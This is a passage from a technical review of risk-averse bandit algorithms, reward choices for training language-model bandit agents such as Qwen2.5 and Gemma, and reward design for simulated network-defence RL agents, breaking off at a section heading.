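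At ρ = 1, picking arm 1 in 10% of rounds adds 0.076 to the per-round regret through the first term and only 0.0036 through the second. At ρ = 4.8, the arms are tied and the first term is zero. An agent that splits its picks evenly between them still has a regret of 0.01 per round, whereas switching between tied arms adds no regret in an ordinary bandit.

This is a problem for MV-LCB, the team's adaptation of UCB. MV-LCB subtracts a bonus of (5 + ρ)√(log T / n) from each arm's estimated score, where n is the number of times it has picked that arm, and then picks the arm with the lowest result. If one arm is clearly best, regret per round falls to zero almost as fast as 1/T. If two arms are tied, the algorithm keeps picking both to find out which is better, and its regret per round never falls.

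The team's second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this by committing to one arm. It tries all arms equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then plays the one with the best estimated score for the rest of the run. With K arms and about K(T/14)^(2/3) rounds of exploration, its expected regret per round is at most 2K/T^(1/3) on any problem with rewards between 0 and 1.

But ExpExp can't correct a mistake. With two arms and T = 10,000, it tries each arm about 80 times. If the rewards in the example are normally distributed, that is nearly always enough to identify arm 2 as better at ρ = 1. At ρ = 4, where arm 2 is better by only 0.16, the agent would settle on arm 1 in about 38% of runs.

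Sani and colleagues simulated each setting 500 times. On a problem with two clearly different arms, both parts of MV-LCB's regret fell towards zero at the same rate. They then searched a grid of problems for each algorithm's worst case at each horizon. ExpExp's worst regret kept falling as the horizon grew, while MV-LCB's levelled off.

### How fast the regret must grow

Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, worked out how slowly mean-variance regret can grow when it is summed over the run instead of divided by T. On a fixed problem, it must grow at least as fast as log T, the same rate as for ordinary regret, and a version of MV-LCB achieves this if there is a single best arm. On the worst problem for each horizon, it must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. At a million rounds, ignoring constants,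 that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

The exploration risk explains the difference. Telling apart two arms whose scores differ by Δ takes around 1/Δ² picks. In an ordinary bandit, each of those picks adds Δ to the regret, so the total is around 1/Δ. Under mean-variance, each pick also adds up to Γ², which can stay large when Δ is tiny, so the total can be around 1/Δ². An agent that explores less than this may settle on the wrong arm and lose Δ in each of T rounds. The worst case is the Δ at which these two losses are equal, about T^(−1/3), which gives a total regret of about T^(2/3). No algorithm can have a better worst-case rate, and ExpExp's bound matches it.

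Even an agent that knows every arm's distribution may do better by switching arms. Vakili and Zhao give an example with two rounds, ρ = 1, and normally distributed rewards. One arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has mean 1 and variance 2.1. The first arm has the better score, and picking it twice gives an expected total of 1. But if its first reward is high, the arm with the higher mean is likely to give a second reward closer to the first. Switching whenever the first reward is at least 0.5 lowers the expected total to below 0.7. On a fixed problem with a single best arm, the advantage of such switching stays below a constant no matter how long the run is.

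In *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2018) later proved a harsher result for the mean-variance of rewards, that worst-case regret must grow in proportion to T. They attribute this to variance in the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent facing the tied arms settles on arm 1 in half its runs and arm 2 in the other half. Its choices are steady within each run, but the difference between the arms' means adds 0.01 to the variance across runs in every round after it settles.

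Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, object to penalising an agent for switching between equally good arms. They define the regret of each pick as the difference between that arm's risk score and the best arm's, so switching between tied arms adds no regret. Under this definition, they prove that regret need only grow as log T, where T is the number of picks, for any score that is a continuous function of the mean and variance.

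Some useful scores are not continuous. For example, a user might want the arm with the best mean among those whose variance is below a limit. A small error in estimating the variance can then make an acceptable arm look unacceptable. Zimin and colleagues' method for such scores works as long as no arm's variance is exactly at the limit.

### Scoring an arm by its worst rewards

Users can also apply CVaR to the rewards of an arm. For the two arms above, with normally distributed rewards, it is:

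| Share of rewards counted | CVaR of arm 1 | CVaR of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | −1.06 | 0.39 |
| Worst 20% | −0.40 | 0.52 |
| Worst 50% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| All (the mean) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Here higher is better. Arm 2 is preferred until the share reaches about 87%.

*Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* (Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud, 2014) introduces MARAB, an algorithm for problems such as energy management, where trying a bad option can be very expensive. MARAB estimates each arm's CVaR from that arm's lowest rewards so far. It then subtracts a penalty that is larger for arms it has picked less often, where UCB would add a bonus.

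The penalty keeps the agent away from unfamiliar arms, but it also makes early mistakes hard to correct. While the agent isn't picking an arm, that arm's estimate stays the same and its penalty slowly grows. Galichet and colleagues acknowledge that an arm with poor first rewards has little chance of being picked again, and the greedy agent has the same fault.

A simpler algorithm, MIN, picks the arm whose lowest reward so far is highest. Its proven guarantees assume that the arm with the best mean also has the highest minimum reward, and that rewards near each arm's minimum are not too rare. Under these assumptions, an unlucky start can't permanently rule out the best arm, because its lowest observed reward never falls below its true minimum and every other arm eventually gives a reward below that level. MIN's ordinary regret then grows only as log T. The first assumption fails for rewards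 of 0 or 1, because every arm's minimum is 0 unless it always gives 1.

The team tested the algorithms on 1,000 artificial problems with 20 arms, for 2,000 and 4,000 rounds, and measured ordinary regret. UCB did best overall when its bonus was well tuned. MARAB had somewhat higher regret but was much less sensitive to tuning. When each algorithm's regrets were sorted from lowest to highest, MARAB's were lower than ExpExp's over about 70% of the range. But MARAB's highest regrets were worse than ExpExp's, even though MARAB is designed to avoid bad rewards. Some of the spread in regret comes from differences between the problems.

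MV-LCB had the highest regret, partly because the tests were too short for it. With 20 arms and 2,000 rounds, each arm is picked 100 times on average. At the team's setting of ρ = 2, the bonus after 100 picks is still 1.9, and the largest possible difference between two arms' scores is 2, so the algorithm had barely begun to favour the better arms. It also wasn't designed to minimise ordinary regret.

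To check whether MARAB avoided risky arms, the team looked at the lowest rewards each algorithm received. MARAB did well, and slightly better than UCB on a battery-management problem. But the team first averaged each round's rewards over 40 runs, so a very bad reward in a single run would hardly show.

### When a mixture beats every single arm

Each measure so far has had a best arm, or several that tie. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some measures the best policy is to keep picking several arms in fixed proportions. One such measure is Gini deviation, half the average difference between two randomly drawn rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1 with mean p, it equals p(1 − p). An arm with mean 0.4 has a Gini deviation of 0.24, and an arm with mean 0.9 has 0.09. Picking the first arm in 80% of rounds and the second in 20% gives an overall mean of 0.5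 and a Gini deviation of 0.25, higher than either arm alone.

In this framework, higher values are better, so the agent tries to make its rewards more varied. A user who wanted steady rewards would minimise Gini deviation and always pick the second arm. Mean-median deviation, another measure for which mixtures of arms do best, also increases with spread. For the mean and CVaR, a single arm is still best. A single arm is also best for the mean-variance score if the agent fixes its proportions in advance, because mixing arms with different means only adds variance.

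To learn a mixture, Tatlı and colleagues' algorithms estimate each arm's whole distribution and use the estimates to calculate the best proportions. One version then picks whichever arm is furthest below its target share. If an arm's target share is 20%, picking it log T times is not enough. The suffix-failure rate doesn't make sense for such an agent because there is no single best arm to abandon, so a tester would have to compare the agent's shares with the best ones. A follow-up, *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025), leaves open how low regret can go in these problems and whether algorithms that don't know the horizon can learn the best mixture when rewards take values other than 0 and 1.

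### Steady rewards in a failed run

None of these scores reliably detects an agent that occasionally settles on the wrong arm, as agents A and B from the opening example show. Their two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Both arms have a variance of 0.24, so the better arm has the better mean-variance score at any ρ above 0. The table gives each agent's results over 1,000 rounds.

| | Average reward | Variance of rewards within a run | Score at ρ = 1 |
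|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5800 | 0.2436 | −0.336 |
| Agent B, successful run | 0.5900 | 0.2419 | −0.348 |
| Agent B, failed run | 0.4000 | 0.2400 | −0.160 |
| Agent B, averaged over runs | 0.5805 | 0.2418 | −0.339 |

B's failed runs have the lowest variance because the agent picks the same arm almost every time. Their low average reward gives them a bad score at ρ = 1, but averaging over runs hides this, as it does with ordinary regret. B has a higher average reward and a lower variance than A, so it scores better than A at every value of ρ.

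Sani and colleagues illustrate the difference with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives a reward of 1. One agent alternates between them. Its rewards have a variance of 0.25 within each run, but its total is the same in every run. Another agent picks an arm at random at the start and never switches. Its rewards don't vary within a run, but its total over 1,000 rounds is either 0 or 1,000. Both agents have an average regret of 500 over those 1,000 rounds, but the standard deviation of regret between runs is 0 for the first and 500 for the second.

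Vakili and Zhao connect these two kinds of risk to different users. Someone holding a financial security may want to avoid fluctuations along the way, while someone saving for retirement may care mainly about the final amount. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, instead separate the average risk of the individual choices in a single run from the risk of the whole sequence of losses. Both risks can be low in a run that has settled on a steady but inferior arm.

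The choice can change which arm is best. Arm 2 in the earlier example is much safer for a single reward, as measured by CVaR at 5%. Over 1,000 rounds, the luck in individual rewards mostly averages out. Arm 1's total has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 32, while arm 2's has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 6. The average of the worst 5% of totals is about 935 for arm 1 and 787 for arm 2. Arm 1 is safer for the total in runs longer than about 70 rounds.

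When a hospital treats 1,000 different patients, luck doesn't average out for any one of them, because each patient receives only one reward. The hospital should therefore look at the distribution of individual rewards. A user who depends on the total from one run should look at how totals or regret vary across runs, for example by using CVaR, as some training methods do.

### When is risk aversion justified?

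Penalizing variance penalizes unusually high rewards as well as unusually low ones. Suppose one arm always pays 0 and another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second arm never pays less than the first, but its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so the first arm has the better mean-variance score at any ρ below 5. Sani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that, in expected utility theory, the score is justified only if rewards are normally distributed. A normal distribution has the same spread above and below the mean, so its variance is a fair guide to bad outcomes. For lopsided rewards, they suggest using CVaR instead.

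But CVaR depends only on the rewards in its tail. On the instance with means 0.6 and 0.4, the worst 40% of rewards are zeros for both arms, so both have a CVaR of 0 at any share up to 40%. Widening the share to 50% gives 0.2 for the better arm and 0 for the other. A wider tail is also easier to estimate. In Rivera Cardoso and Xu's bound, the estimation error is inversely proportional to the share, so a share of 5% needs about 16 times as many samples as a share of 20% for the same error bound.

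The user still has to choose ρ or the tail share, and data about the arms can't determine either. The value of ρ depends on the units, so multiplying all the rewards by ten moves the switching point in the example from 4.8 to 48. Zimin and colleagues suggest using the standard deviation instead of the variance, which removes this problem. Ranking arms by their means is also a value judgement, since it treats a large loss for one patient as equal to many small losses for others that add up to the same amount. Reporting where the preferred arm changes, such as ρ = 4.8 or a tail share of 87%, lets users with different attitudes to risk use the same result.

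The hardest disagreement is about whose risk counts. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma says that an agent acting for an individual user may need to be risk-averse, as many people are in their own choices. If it acts for a designer or distributor with many copies in use, she argues that it should be risk-neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly gives a better total outcome across the copies. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats matching the user's attitude to risk as central to making an agent act as the user expects, but adds that developers have interests and moral duties of their own.

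Thoma's case for risk neutrality depends on independent runs, as does the news site's reason for using the mean. Thoma's case is also weaker when different people bear the losses. Rivera Cardoso and Xu describe a drug dose that is best for the average patient but seriously harms 5% of patients. Treating more patients makes the average outcome more predictable, but it doesn't reduce the harm to those patients.

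## Three training rewards for the same bandit task: lower regret, more abandoned best arms

A better prompt can only bring out exploration that a language model is already capable of. Developers can also train the model on bandit problems, but they must then choose what to reward. In *When Greedy Wins* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained the same models with three different rewards, and also taught them to copy UCB directly. The trained 7-billion-parameter agents earned about as much on average as UCB and Thompson sampling, but they abandoned the best arm in 5% to 9% of their runs, while the untrained model of that size never did.

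### Four ways to train one model

The team used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). In each round, the prompt listed how often the model had picked each of five arms and the average reward from each. The model reasoned in writing and then chose an arm. Training runs lasted 50 rounds.

The team trained models on two kinds of problem. In one, rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, and the team drew each arm's mean from a standard normal distribution. In the other, rewards were 0 or 1, and the team drew each arm's mean uniformly between 0 and 1. They didn't train on problems like Krishnamurthy and colleagues' instance, in which one arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the rest have 0.4. A model trained on those could learn to try arms in turn until it found one with an average reward above 0.5, which would be useless on other problems.

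Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 32,768 examples of UCB's decisions, each with the calculation written out. The model learned to reproduce both the calculation and the choice. This version of UCB uses a bonus of 0.5 × √(log t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the arm has been picked so far.

The other three methods used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own choices and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new runs, or 3,200 choices. The methods differed in the reward:

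- RL-OG uses the payout from the chosen arm.
- RL-STG uses a score based on the arms' true means, from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best.
- RL-ALG gives 1 if UCB would have picked the same arm after the same history, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three arms have means of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the agent picks the second. The RL-OG reward is random and will usually be between −1.5 and 2.5. The RL-STG reward is always 0.75, because the arm's mean is three quarters of the way from the worst mean to the best. The lack of noise makes it easier to learn which choices were good, but the developer has to know the true means, so RL-STG works only in simulation. The RL-ALG reward depends on each arm's average reward and number of pulls when the agent made its choice.

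### Higher rewards, and a second peak

The team tested each agent on 64 runs of 300 rounds, each six times as long as a training run. The table gives the results for the 7B model, trained and tested on normally distributed rewards. It counts suffix failures from round 150 onward.

| Agent | Average reward | Picks of the best arm | Greedy picks in first 50 rounds | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
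| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.90 | 67.6% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 67.0% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 48.7% | 0% |
| SFT | 1.05 | 81.3% | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| RL-OG | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% over 300 rounds; 78.3% | 4.7% |
| RL-STG | 1.01 | 81.1% | 83.7% | 6.2% |
| RL-ALG | 1.05 | 85.7% | 85.4% | 9.4% |

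RL-OG has two figures in its cell because it was the least greedy of the trained agents at first but nearly as greedy as the others by the end of the run.

RL-ALG picked the best arm more often than UCB, yet failed twice as often. If RL-ALG almost never picked the best arm in its failed runs, it picked that arm in about 95% of rounds in its other runs, compared with about 85% for UCB. Like Agent B in the opening example, it failed rarely and otherwise succeeded very quickly. Histograms of how often each run picked the best arm had one peak for the untrained model and two for the trained agents, one near zero and one near 100%.

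The best agents' average rewards are too close to rank them. If two agents received independent payouts, randomness in the payouts alone would give the difference between their averages a standard error of about 0.01, which equals the difference between RL-ALG and UCB.

The greedy agent failed in a quarter of its runs but earned only 0.03 less per round than UCB, partly because some failures lose very little reward. When five means come from this distribution, the best two differ by less than 0.1 in about 11% of instances.

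### Why an agent that copies UCB can become greedier than UCB

UCB made the greedy choice, the arm with the highest average so far, in 83% of the first 50 rounds. It spent five of the other rounds trying each arm once. In the remaining 45, it chose greedily about 93% of the time, so a 50-round run contains only about three examples of UCB returning to an arm with a lower average.

Chen and colleagues argue that this imbalance also affects RL-ALG. UCB's bonuses shrink as the run goes on, and agreeing with it increasingly means picking the greedy arm. The RL-ALG agent settled on its own version of the formula, which appeared in 98% of its written reasoning:

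$$\bar{\mu}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

UCB uses log t instead of log(n + 1), so its bonus for an arm grows while the agent picks other arms. In the learned formula, the bonus depends only on the agent's picks of that arm, so it stays the same until the agent picks that arm again.

Suppose the best arm has averaged 0.2 after 2 picks, and its rival has averaged 0.7 after 48. With C = 0.5, the scores are:

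| Rule | Best arm | Rival | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB at round 50 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Best arm |
| Learned formula | 0.57 | 0.84 | Rival |

UCB returns to the best arm and may correct its mistake. Under the learned formula, the best arm's score stays at 0.57 while the rival's score falls towards its true mean. If that mean is about 0.7, the agent will never return to the best arm.

A larger C makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. In a sample of the trained model's reasoning, C was 1. The best arm's score would then be 0.94, and the agent would return to it after about 75 picks of the rival. But if the best arm had averaged −0.1 over its two picks, its score would be 0.64 and the agent would still never return. In that case, UCB with C = 0.5 would return at around round 385, after the test ends.

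The imbalance explains SFT better than RL-ALG. SFT learns from UCB's own histories, in which UCB has already returned to neglected arms. RL-ALG compares the agent's choice with the one UCB would make given the agent's history. If the agent ignores the arm UCB would pick, UCB would usually pick the same arm in the next round, so the agent loses the reward again if it still ignores that arm. In the example, UCB's choice switches to the best arm at about round 35, so an agent that never returned to that arm would get no reward for roughly the last 15 rounds of a training run.

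Poor arithmetic may explain why the habit survived. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct UCB formula but got the logarithms and square roots wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that training then penalised the formula for bad choices caused by these errors. The finished agent still made such mistakes. In the sample, it left out the square root and gave an arm picked twice a bonus of 0.55 instead of 0.74.

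The teacher was also risky to copy. Its UCB bonus uses a constant of 0.5, while the optimized constant for normally distributed rewards with variance 1 is √2, so it explores as if the variance were only 1/8. According to Fan and Glynn's result on underestimated noise, its failure rate in very long runs should fall only as T to the power −1/8, where T is the length of the run. A run ten times longer would then reduce the failure rate by only about a quarter.

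When rewards were 0 or 1, the RL-ALG agent instead learned a bonus of C/√n. This has the same form and weakness as the small bonus that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used.

### Does RL-STG change the best policy?

*When Greedy Wins* presents the RL-STG reward as a way to reduce noise without changing the optimal policy. This is true of two of its three steps. Replacing a payout with its mean doesn't change any policy's expected reward. Subtracting the worst arm's mean lowers every policy's reward on that instance by the same amount.

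The third step divides by the instance's largest gap. This changes how much each instance counts, which can change the best way to explore, because a bandit agent doesn't know which instance it is facing and has to use one policy for all of them. The claim does hold for an agent that knows the instance, since dividing by the gap doesn't change which arm is best.

Suppose a run has three rounds and two arms, and rewards have no noise. The agent knows the first arm's mean. The second arm is better by 10 in 20% of instances and worse by 1 in the rest, so the agent can learn which by trying it once.

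| Policy | Expected regret | Expected regret after dividing by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Try the second arm once, then pick the better arm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Never try the second arm | 6.0 | 0.6 |

With ordinary regret, the agent should try the second arm. After division, a missed gain of 10 counts no more than a loss of 1, so the agent should never try that arm. In other examples, the division could encourage exploration.

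The effect was probably smaller in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The highest and lowest of five means drawn from their normal distribution differ by between about 1.0 and 3.9 in 90% of instances, so the weights differ by a factor of about four over that range. RL-STG and RL-OG earned the same average reward over 300 rounds, and their failure counts differed by one run.

### How far ahead training looks

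For RL-OG and RL-STG, the team used a discount factor of 0.95 per round, so a reward 14 rounds after a choice counts about half as much as an immediate one. At the first round, all 50 rounds of a run together count only as much as about 18 undiscounted rounds. Developers often discount because distant rewards are noisy evidence about a present choice, but discounting also gives less weight to the main benefit of exploration, which comes later.

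Suppose that trying a neglected arm once gives up 0.5 in expected reward and has a 5% chance of revealing an arm that is better by 0.5 in every later round. The expected gain is 0.025 per later round.

| Rounds that count | Expected gain | Worth giving up 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Next 49, discounted at 0.95 | 0.44 | No |
| Next 49, undiscounted | 1.2 | Yes |
| Next 299, undiscounted | 7.5 | Yes |

An agent that learned its training objective perfectly would skip this try, although it would be well worth making in the 300-round test.

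RL-ALG has a discount of zero, so each choice is rewarded only for agreeing with UCB. UCB's choice already includes a bonus for exploration, which makes this less short-sighted than it sounds. But training still stops at round 50, so the agent isn't penalized for failing to return to an arm after that.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* argues that an agent trained only to maximize reward can learn to explore. This requires problems with a recurring structure, an agent with a memory, and training that can connect choices with much later rewards. Chen and colleagues' agents meet the first two conditions, since their problems come from one distribution and the prompt contains a summary of the history. The discount and the short training runs make the third condition harder to meet.

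### How strong is the evidence for more failures?

In 64 runs each, RL-ALG failed six times (9.4%) and UCB failed three times (4.7%). If the two agents were equally reliable, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.5 for a split at least this uneven. Both agents faced the same 64 seeds, but a paired test would also be inconclusive. Even if RL-ALG failed on every seed where UCB did, leaving three seeds where only RL-ALG failed, the p-value would be 0.25. A tester would need about 460 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.7% and 9.4%.

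The evidence is somewhat stronger when the trained agents are compared with the untrained 7B model, which had no failures. The probability is about 0.03 for RL-ALG, with six failures, 0.12 for SFT and RL-STG, with four each, and 0.24 for RL-OG, with three. Only the RL-ALG value is below 0.05, and a low value is more likely to turn up by chance in four comparisons than in one.

The 3B model gives a different picture:

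| 3B agent | Average reward | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.43 | 12.5% |
| SFT | 1.04 | 9.4% |
| RL-OG | 0.69 | 7.8% |
| RL-STG | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| RL-ALG | 0.95 | 17.2% |

The untrained 3B model failed in eight runs, more often than three of the four trained agents did. RL-STG failed in only one. The probability of a split that uneven by chance is again about 0.03, so the evidence that RL-STG made the 3B model more reliable is about as strong as the evidence that RL-ALG made the 7B model less reliable. The claim that training makes early failure more likely therefore fits the 7B results but not the 3B ones.

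Before training, the 7B model picked the greedy arm in 49% of the first 50 rounds, and the 3B model in 86%. Reinforcement learning steadily reduced exploration in the 7B model, but in the 3B model it first increased exploration and then reduced it. RL-STG had a low failure rate, but it picked the best arm in only 57% of rounds. The 3B model came close to UCB's average reward only with a teacher.

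The way the tested version of each agent was chosen may also have affected these numbers. The team saved each reinforcement-learning agent every 100 steps and kept the version with the lowest regret. Suppose all five versions fail in 5% of runs. A 64-run test of one version would include 3.2 failures on average, but the version with the fewest failures among the five would average only 1.3. If the team used the same runs to choose the version and to report its results, the published failure rate would be too low. Choosing by average regret can also favour a greedier version whose quick successes outweigh its failures.

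The appendix's regret plots leave out outliers, the runs with regret far above the upper quartile. Many of the worst failures would be among these runs.

### New reward distributions

Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on problems they hadn't trained on. SFT was fragile when trained only on rewards of 0 or 1. When rewards were negative, the 7B agent often added them up incorrectly and then ignored its own calculations. In one test, it failed to pick the arm it had scored highest 78% of the time. Lowering all the means by 1 raised this to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. SFT trained on normally distributed rewards, which are often negative, kept agreeing with UCB on every type of problem.

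RL-ALG did better than SFT when the rewards changed from 0 or 1 to normally distributed values. RL-OG and RL-STG varied more in their worst results on unfamiliar distributions. On problems with ten arms instead of five, the untrained 7B model stopped improving early, while the trained agents still did well.

The trained agents handled noise less well when it made the arms harder to tell apart. In one set of tests, the arms' means stayed between 0 and 1 while the rewards had a variance of up to 5. The agents committed too early on these problems, and RL-OG began to show a slight advantage.

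In another test, the team increased both the spread of the arms' means and the variance of their rewards, so the problem was no harder. The two agents that copied UCB matched its choices more often than on the original problems. UCB's bonus stayed the same size while the rewards grew, which made UCB greedier. Often matching a teacher's choices is therefore weak evidence of good exploration unless the teacher explores well on that problem.

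### Training that makes a model try more arms

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite effect in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*. They trained Google's Gemma 2 models on rewards from 50-round bandits, much like RL-OG, and the models explored more. The 2-billion-parameter model's regret fell, and the share of arms it had tried at least once dropped early in training but ended 12% higher than before training.

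The studies measure different things. An agent can try every arm and still abandon the best one, as the greedy agent did in a quarter of Chen and colleagues' runs. The models also behaved differently before training. On ten-armed problems, Gemma initially tried only 40% of the arms, so it could improve a lot by trying the rest. Training could move both kinds of model towards the same strategy of trying each arm and then quickly settling on one.

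Schmied and colleagues also added 1 to the reward whenever the model picked an arm for the first time. This raised the share of arms tried from about 50% to 70% and reduced regret further. But the bonus applies only to the first try, so if the best arm gives a poor reward on that try, the model gets no extra reward for trying it again.

When the team asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to calculate UCB scores, 87% of its calculations identified the right arm. But in 64% of the rounds with a correct calculation, the model picked the best-scoring arm it had already tried, when UCB would have picked an untried one. SFT on UCB's decisions brought the 2-billion-parameter model close to UCB's regret, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

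Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, also trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's choices. They ran each agent 30 times on each of 16 kinds of bandit problem and compared agents in pairs, counting a win when one agent's average reward was significantly higher by a t-test. Training raised Flash's win rate from 28% to 66%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a summarised history, won 60%, and UCB won 91%. Training on easy five-armed problems also helped on hard problems with twenty arms.

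This kind of win rate can miss rare failures, because they increase the variance of regret as well as its mean. At 10,000 rounds, Agent B's average regret is more than four times Agent A's. But with 30 runs of each agent, fewer than one in twenty t-tests would show that A is significantly better, because B usually fails in only one or two runs, which makes its average very uncertain. Most of the other tests would count as inconclusive.

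Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each agent's average regret over time:

$$f(T) = \frac{\lambda_1(\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta_{\min}} + \beta T + \lambda_2$$

Here Δ_min is the gap between the best two arms, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The term βT represents regret that grows at a constant rate. For Agent B, β would be 0.01, because 5% of its runs lose 0.2 per round. A positive β can therefore reveal a constant failure rate if the test includes some failures. By this measure, training moved Flash close to the slow regret growth of a good bandit algorithm, but the small Gemma models still had linear regret with nearly every method.

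### When greedy play is good enough

At 50 rounds, the length of the training runs, Chen and colleagues' greedy agent had the same average reward as UCB, 0.91. Thompson sampling earned 0.77 and RL-OG 0.81, because they were still exploring. Someone who needs many independent 50-round runs and cares only about total reward would have little reason to prefer UCB to greedy play on these problems. Training on average reward over such short runs also does little to encourage more exploration than the greedy agent's.

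Greedy play can also work well over longer runs if there are many arms. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) prove that a greedy agent can have nearly the best possible worst-case regret on problems with many or infinitely many arms, if it plays only a random subset of them. They accept that greedy play can have linear regret on a standard bandit, but recommend it for many practical problems because it performs well and needs little computation. Their work builds on earlier studies of greedy play, including *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020).

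The number of arms affects how much an agent loses by abandoning the best one. If the means are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the best two of five arms differ by about 0.17 on average, but the best two of fifty differ by only 0.02. With fifty arms, a greedy agent may often abandon the best one after an unlucky first reward, but it will usually have several others that are nearly as good. A suffix-failure rate would count all those runs as failures. A tester could instead count only runs in which the agent settles on an arm worse than the best by more than a stated amount.

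Knowing how the rewards are structured can also keep a greedy agent from getting stuck on a worse arm. *Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when greedy play has linear regret in problems where the agent knows a finite set of possible reward patterns. Roughly, it avoids linear regret if the rewards from a worse arm are enough to show that the arm isn't the best. For example, if an agent knows that one arm has a mean of 0.6 and the others 0.4, it can tell from an average that settles near 0.4 that it should try another arm. Chen and colleagues kept this shortcut out of their training problems. Without such knowledge, an agent can't tell from an average of 0.4 whether a neglected arm is better.

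## Sparse and dense rewards for network-defence agents, compared on their worst runs

In the bandit experiments, the choice of training reward seemed to affect how often an agent abandoned the best arm, but 64 test runs per agent were too few to be sure. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) made a larger comparison in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, using agents that defend simulated computer networks. They changed the reward while keeping the network, attacker and learning method the same. For each setting, they trained 25 agents and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

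A dense reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step, for example by subtracting a point for each machine the attacker controls. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations, such as when the whole network is clean. Designers often prefer dense rewards because the agent can learn from almost every action. But they must decide how many points each event is worth, and a poor choice can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In the original reward of one popular simulator, the agent loses 10 points for isolating a machine, loses 8 for adding a deceptive machine and gains 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values.

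### Five rewards and two simulated networks

In the Yawning Titan simulator, the team arranged 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines in a line. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and can spread only from machines it already controls. In each step it attacks with 90% probability and otherwise does nothing, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine. In an extended version, it can also place a decoy to stop an attack in advance. Depending on the setup, the attacker moves first in every step, the defender moves first in every step, or the order alternates from a random start, which sometimes gives the attacker two moves in a row.

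MiniCAGE simulates a company network with 13 machines. The attacker has to get from the user machines through an enterprise subnet to an operational server, which it tries to disrupt. The defender has 145 possible actions.

The team trained agents with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions directly, and DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward from each action. The table lists the rewards. A compromised machine is one the attacker controls.

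| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive (SP) | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative (SN) | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative (SPN) | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative (DN) | −1 for each compromised machine | Not used |
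| Complex dense negative (CDN) | As DN, with further penalties of 0.5 for restoring a machine, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing | The standard reward, with penalties that include 10 for a disrupted server and 1 for restoring a machine |

### Scoring agents independently of their training reward

These rewards have different scales. Over 100 steps, SP gives between 0 and 100 points, while DN on 50 machines gives between −5,000 and 0. Rescaling them wouldn't make them comparable, because an agent can get a perfect reward while defending the network badly. SN gives the same reward for 49 compromised machines out of 50 as for none. When the attacker moved first in the extended version of Yawning Titan, SN agents averaged a reward of 0.0, the best possible, even though an average of 9.3 machines were compromised.

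The simulators also calculate rewards at the end of each step, so they miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender immediately restores. Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised machines during the step as well as at the end, and use the larger number:

$$\mathrm{Score}_{GT}(t)=\max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If three machines are compromised during a step and two at the end, the score is 3. The team calls this the ground-truth score and averages it over steps; lower scores are better. When the attacker moves first, no defender can average below 0.90, because the attacker takes at least one machine in 90% of steps. When a defender with decoys moves first, it can average 0.

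When the attacker moved first, SP agents had a perfect average reward of 100 but a score of 0.90, where lower is better. When the defender moved first, their average reward fell to 93.5 while their score improved to 0.27. Someone looking only at the reward would think the agents had become worse.

The score still involves a value judgement, since it counts a user's computer and an operational server equally. It also requires information that a real defender wouldn't have, so Bates and colleagues recommend it for training and evaluation in simulators.

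### Variation over time, between trained agents and between episodes

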